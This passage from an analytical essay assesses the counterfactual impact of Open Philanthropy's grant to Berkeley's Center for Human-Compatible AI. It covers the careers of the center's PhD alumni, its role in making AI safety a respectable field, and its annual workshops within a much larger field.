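Gebru's complaint about a race applies more to other parts of Open Philanthropy's program than to CHAI. The funder had formed what Dewey called a "really active partnership" with OpenAI, which became one of the leading competitors. CHAI did not build frontier models, but four of the 15 alumni on its list went to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, at least two of them to safety teams. Their job titles are not enough to tell whether their work there made the race safer or helped the companies move faster.

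Academic skepticism about the risk itself also continued. In a 2020 debate with Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, Russell argued that the quest for true AI was one of the great existential risks of the time. CHAI had not produced a consensus in its first four years, though no research center could reasonably be expected to.

### What would have happened without CHAI?

Without the grant, Russell would still have worked on value alignment with the three or four doctoral students his other grants could support. Dragan and Abbeel could have supported a few more from their own funds. The group would have been much smaller than it was in 2020, when it had 25 PhD students, and would probably have had no annual workshop or staff to run one.

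But CHAI did not attract all of those students to Berkeley. It lists starting dates for 13 of the 15 former PhD students, and eight of them began in 2016 or earlier, so Berkeley had admitted them before the center existed. The grant may still have kept them working on safety and given them better colleagues.

The other five were Gleave, Milli, Hendrycks, Toyer and Watkins. Gleave, Hendrycks and Toyer took jobs clearly in AI safety, and two of them lead influential nonprofits. Even for these three, it is uncertain how much credit the grant deserves. CHAI's list of publications from 2021 includes several of Hendrycks's papers, all written with Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, who were not among the center's founding professors. Gleave volunteered for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group within effective altruism, so he would probably have looked for safety work anyway. But in 2017, hardly any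 other computer science department had a group of professors and students working on it.

Shah may be the clearest case of CHAI making a difference. He decided for himself that safety mattered, but he was three years into a doctorate on program synthesis. Because CHAI was at the same university, he could change subject without starting again, and the newsletter followed within a year. At a university without such a center, he might have finished his original thesis and tried to enter the field afterward, with less training.

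Other changes would have come without the grant. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had appeared by the time CHAI opened, and safety teams were already forming at OpenAI and DeepMind. The next year, the two teams published joint work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was one of the most influential ideas from early safety research and owed little to CHAI. Dewey called the work a promising direction and said that Open Philanthropy had neither funded it nor played a direct role in it.

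Machine learning academics were also becoming interested in reliability for their own reasons. By 2017 many were studying adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network misidentifies them. These failures were easy to demonstrate and embarrassing for the field, so researchers had reason to study them without a foundation's encouragement. The rapid progress of AI also raised interest. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, students could wonder what such systems might do next without having read Russell's textbook.

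Russell and his staff wrote in 2020 that they believed CHAI's papers had "helped to establish AI safety as a respectable field within mainstream AI". That claim is fair, and the decision by a department at MIT to appoint Hadfield-Menell, whose main subject was alignment, is good evidence for it. Senior scientists also became more open about their concern. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, wrote that *Human Compatible* had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns". Publishers ask for such praise, and a former doctoral student of Pearl's was then a postdoc at CHAI, but few eminent scientists would call themselves converts just to be polite.

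CHAI had less success in changing how people build AI. Its stated aim was to reorient the field toward machines that are uncertain about what people want. Russell's team acknowledged in 2020 that most researchers were unlikely to give up fixed objectives until someone showed that the alternative worked in practice. Companies instead built their assistants on large neural networks and human ratings. By then a researcher could study AI safety without embarrassment, but most who did were not using CHAI's theory.

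### CHAI in a much larger field

The field has grown so much since 2016 that CHAI is now a small part of it. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave roughly 60 times as much to the cause as AI Impacts estimates the whole field spent in 2016. The two figures cover somewhat different kinds of work, but no plausible correction would close the gap. CHAI added only two new graduate students in the year to May 2023.

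Open Philanthropy's study of earlier fields had suggested that a center at one elite university might lead other universities to copy it. Stanford now has a center, and the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026* (2026) announced a day of talks and panels for October, with speakers from universities, AI companies and funders. Sadigh, who was a co-director of the center by 2020, is a personal link to CHAI. But the Stanford center is hard to call a copy, because it has its own emphasis on AI that people can trust in high-stakes settings. At Toronto, professors who had attended CHAI's 2020 workshop were preparing a proposal for an AI safety and governance institute that would cost $12 million to $24 million. Russell's team said only that it hoped to provide "moral and intellectual support" for such efforts, which seems a fair description of its role.

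CHAI still brings the field together at an annual workshop, the tenth of which it scheduled for June 2026 at Asilomar, on the California coast. The workshop's range of subjects had become very broad. The call for posters in *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) suggested 15 topics, including the safety of language models, interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), governance and the formal verification of software. Assistance games and human-AI collaboration together made up one of the 15. This breadth could please a funder that cared more about building a field than about advancing a particular theory.

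The change is easy to see at Berkeley. When BAIR (2026) introduced its graduating PhD students that June, it listed AI safety among their research areas, between generative modeling and human-AI interaction, with no explanation. CHAI's influence should be strongest at Berkeley, so the list is little evidence of change in other computer science departments.
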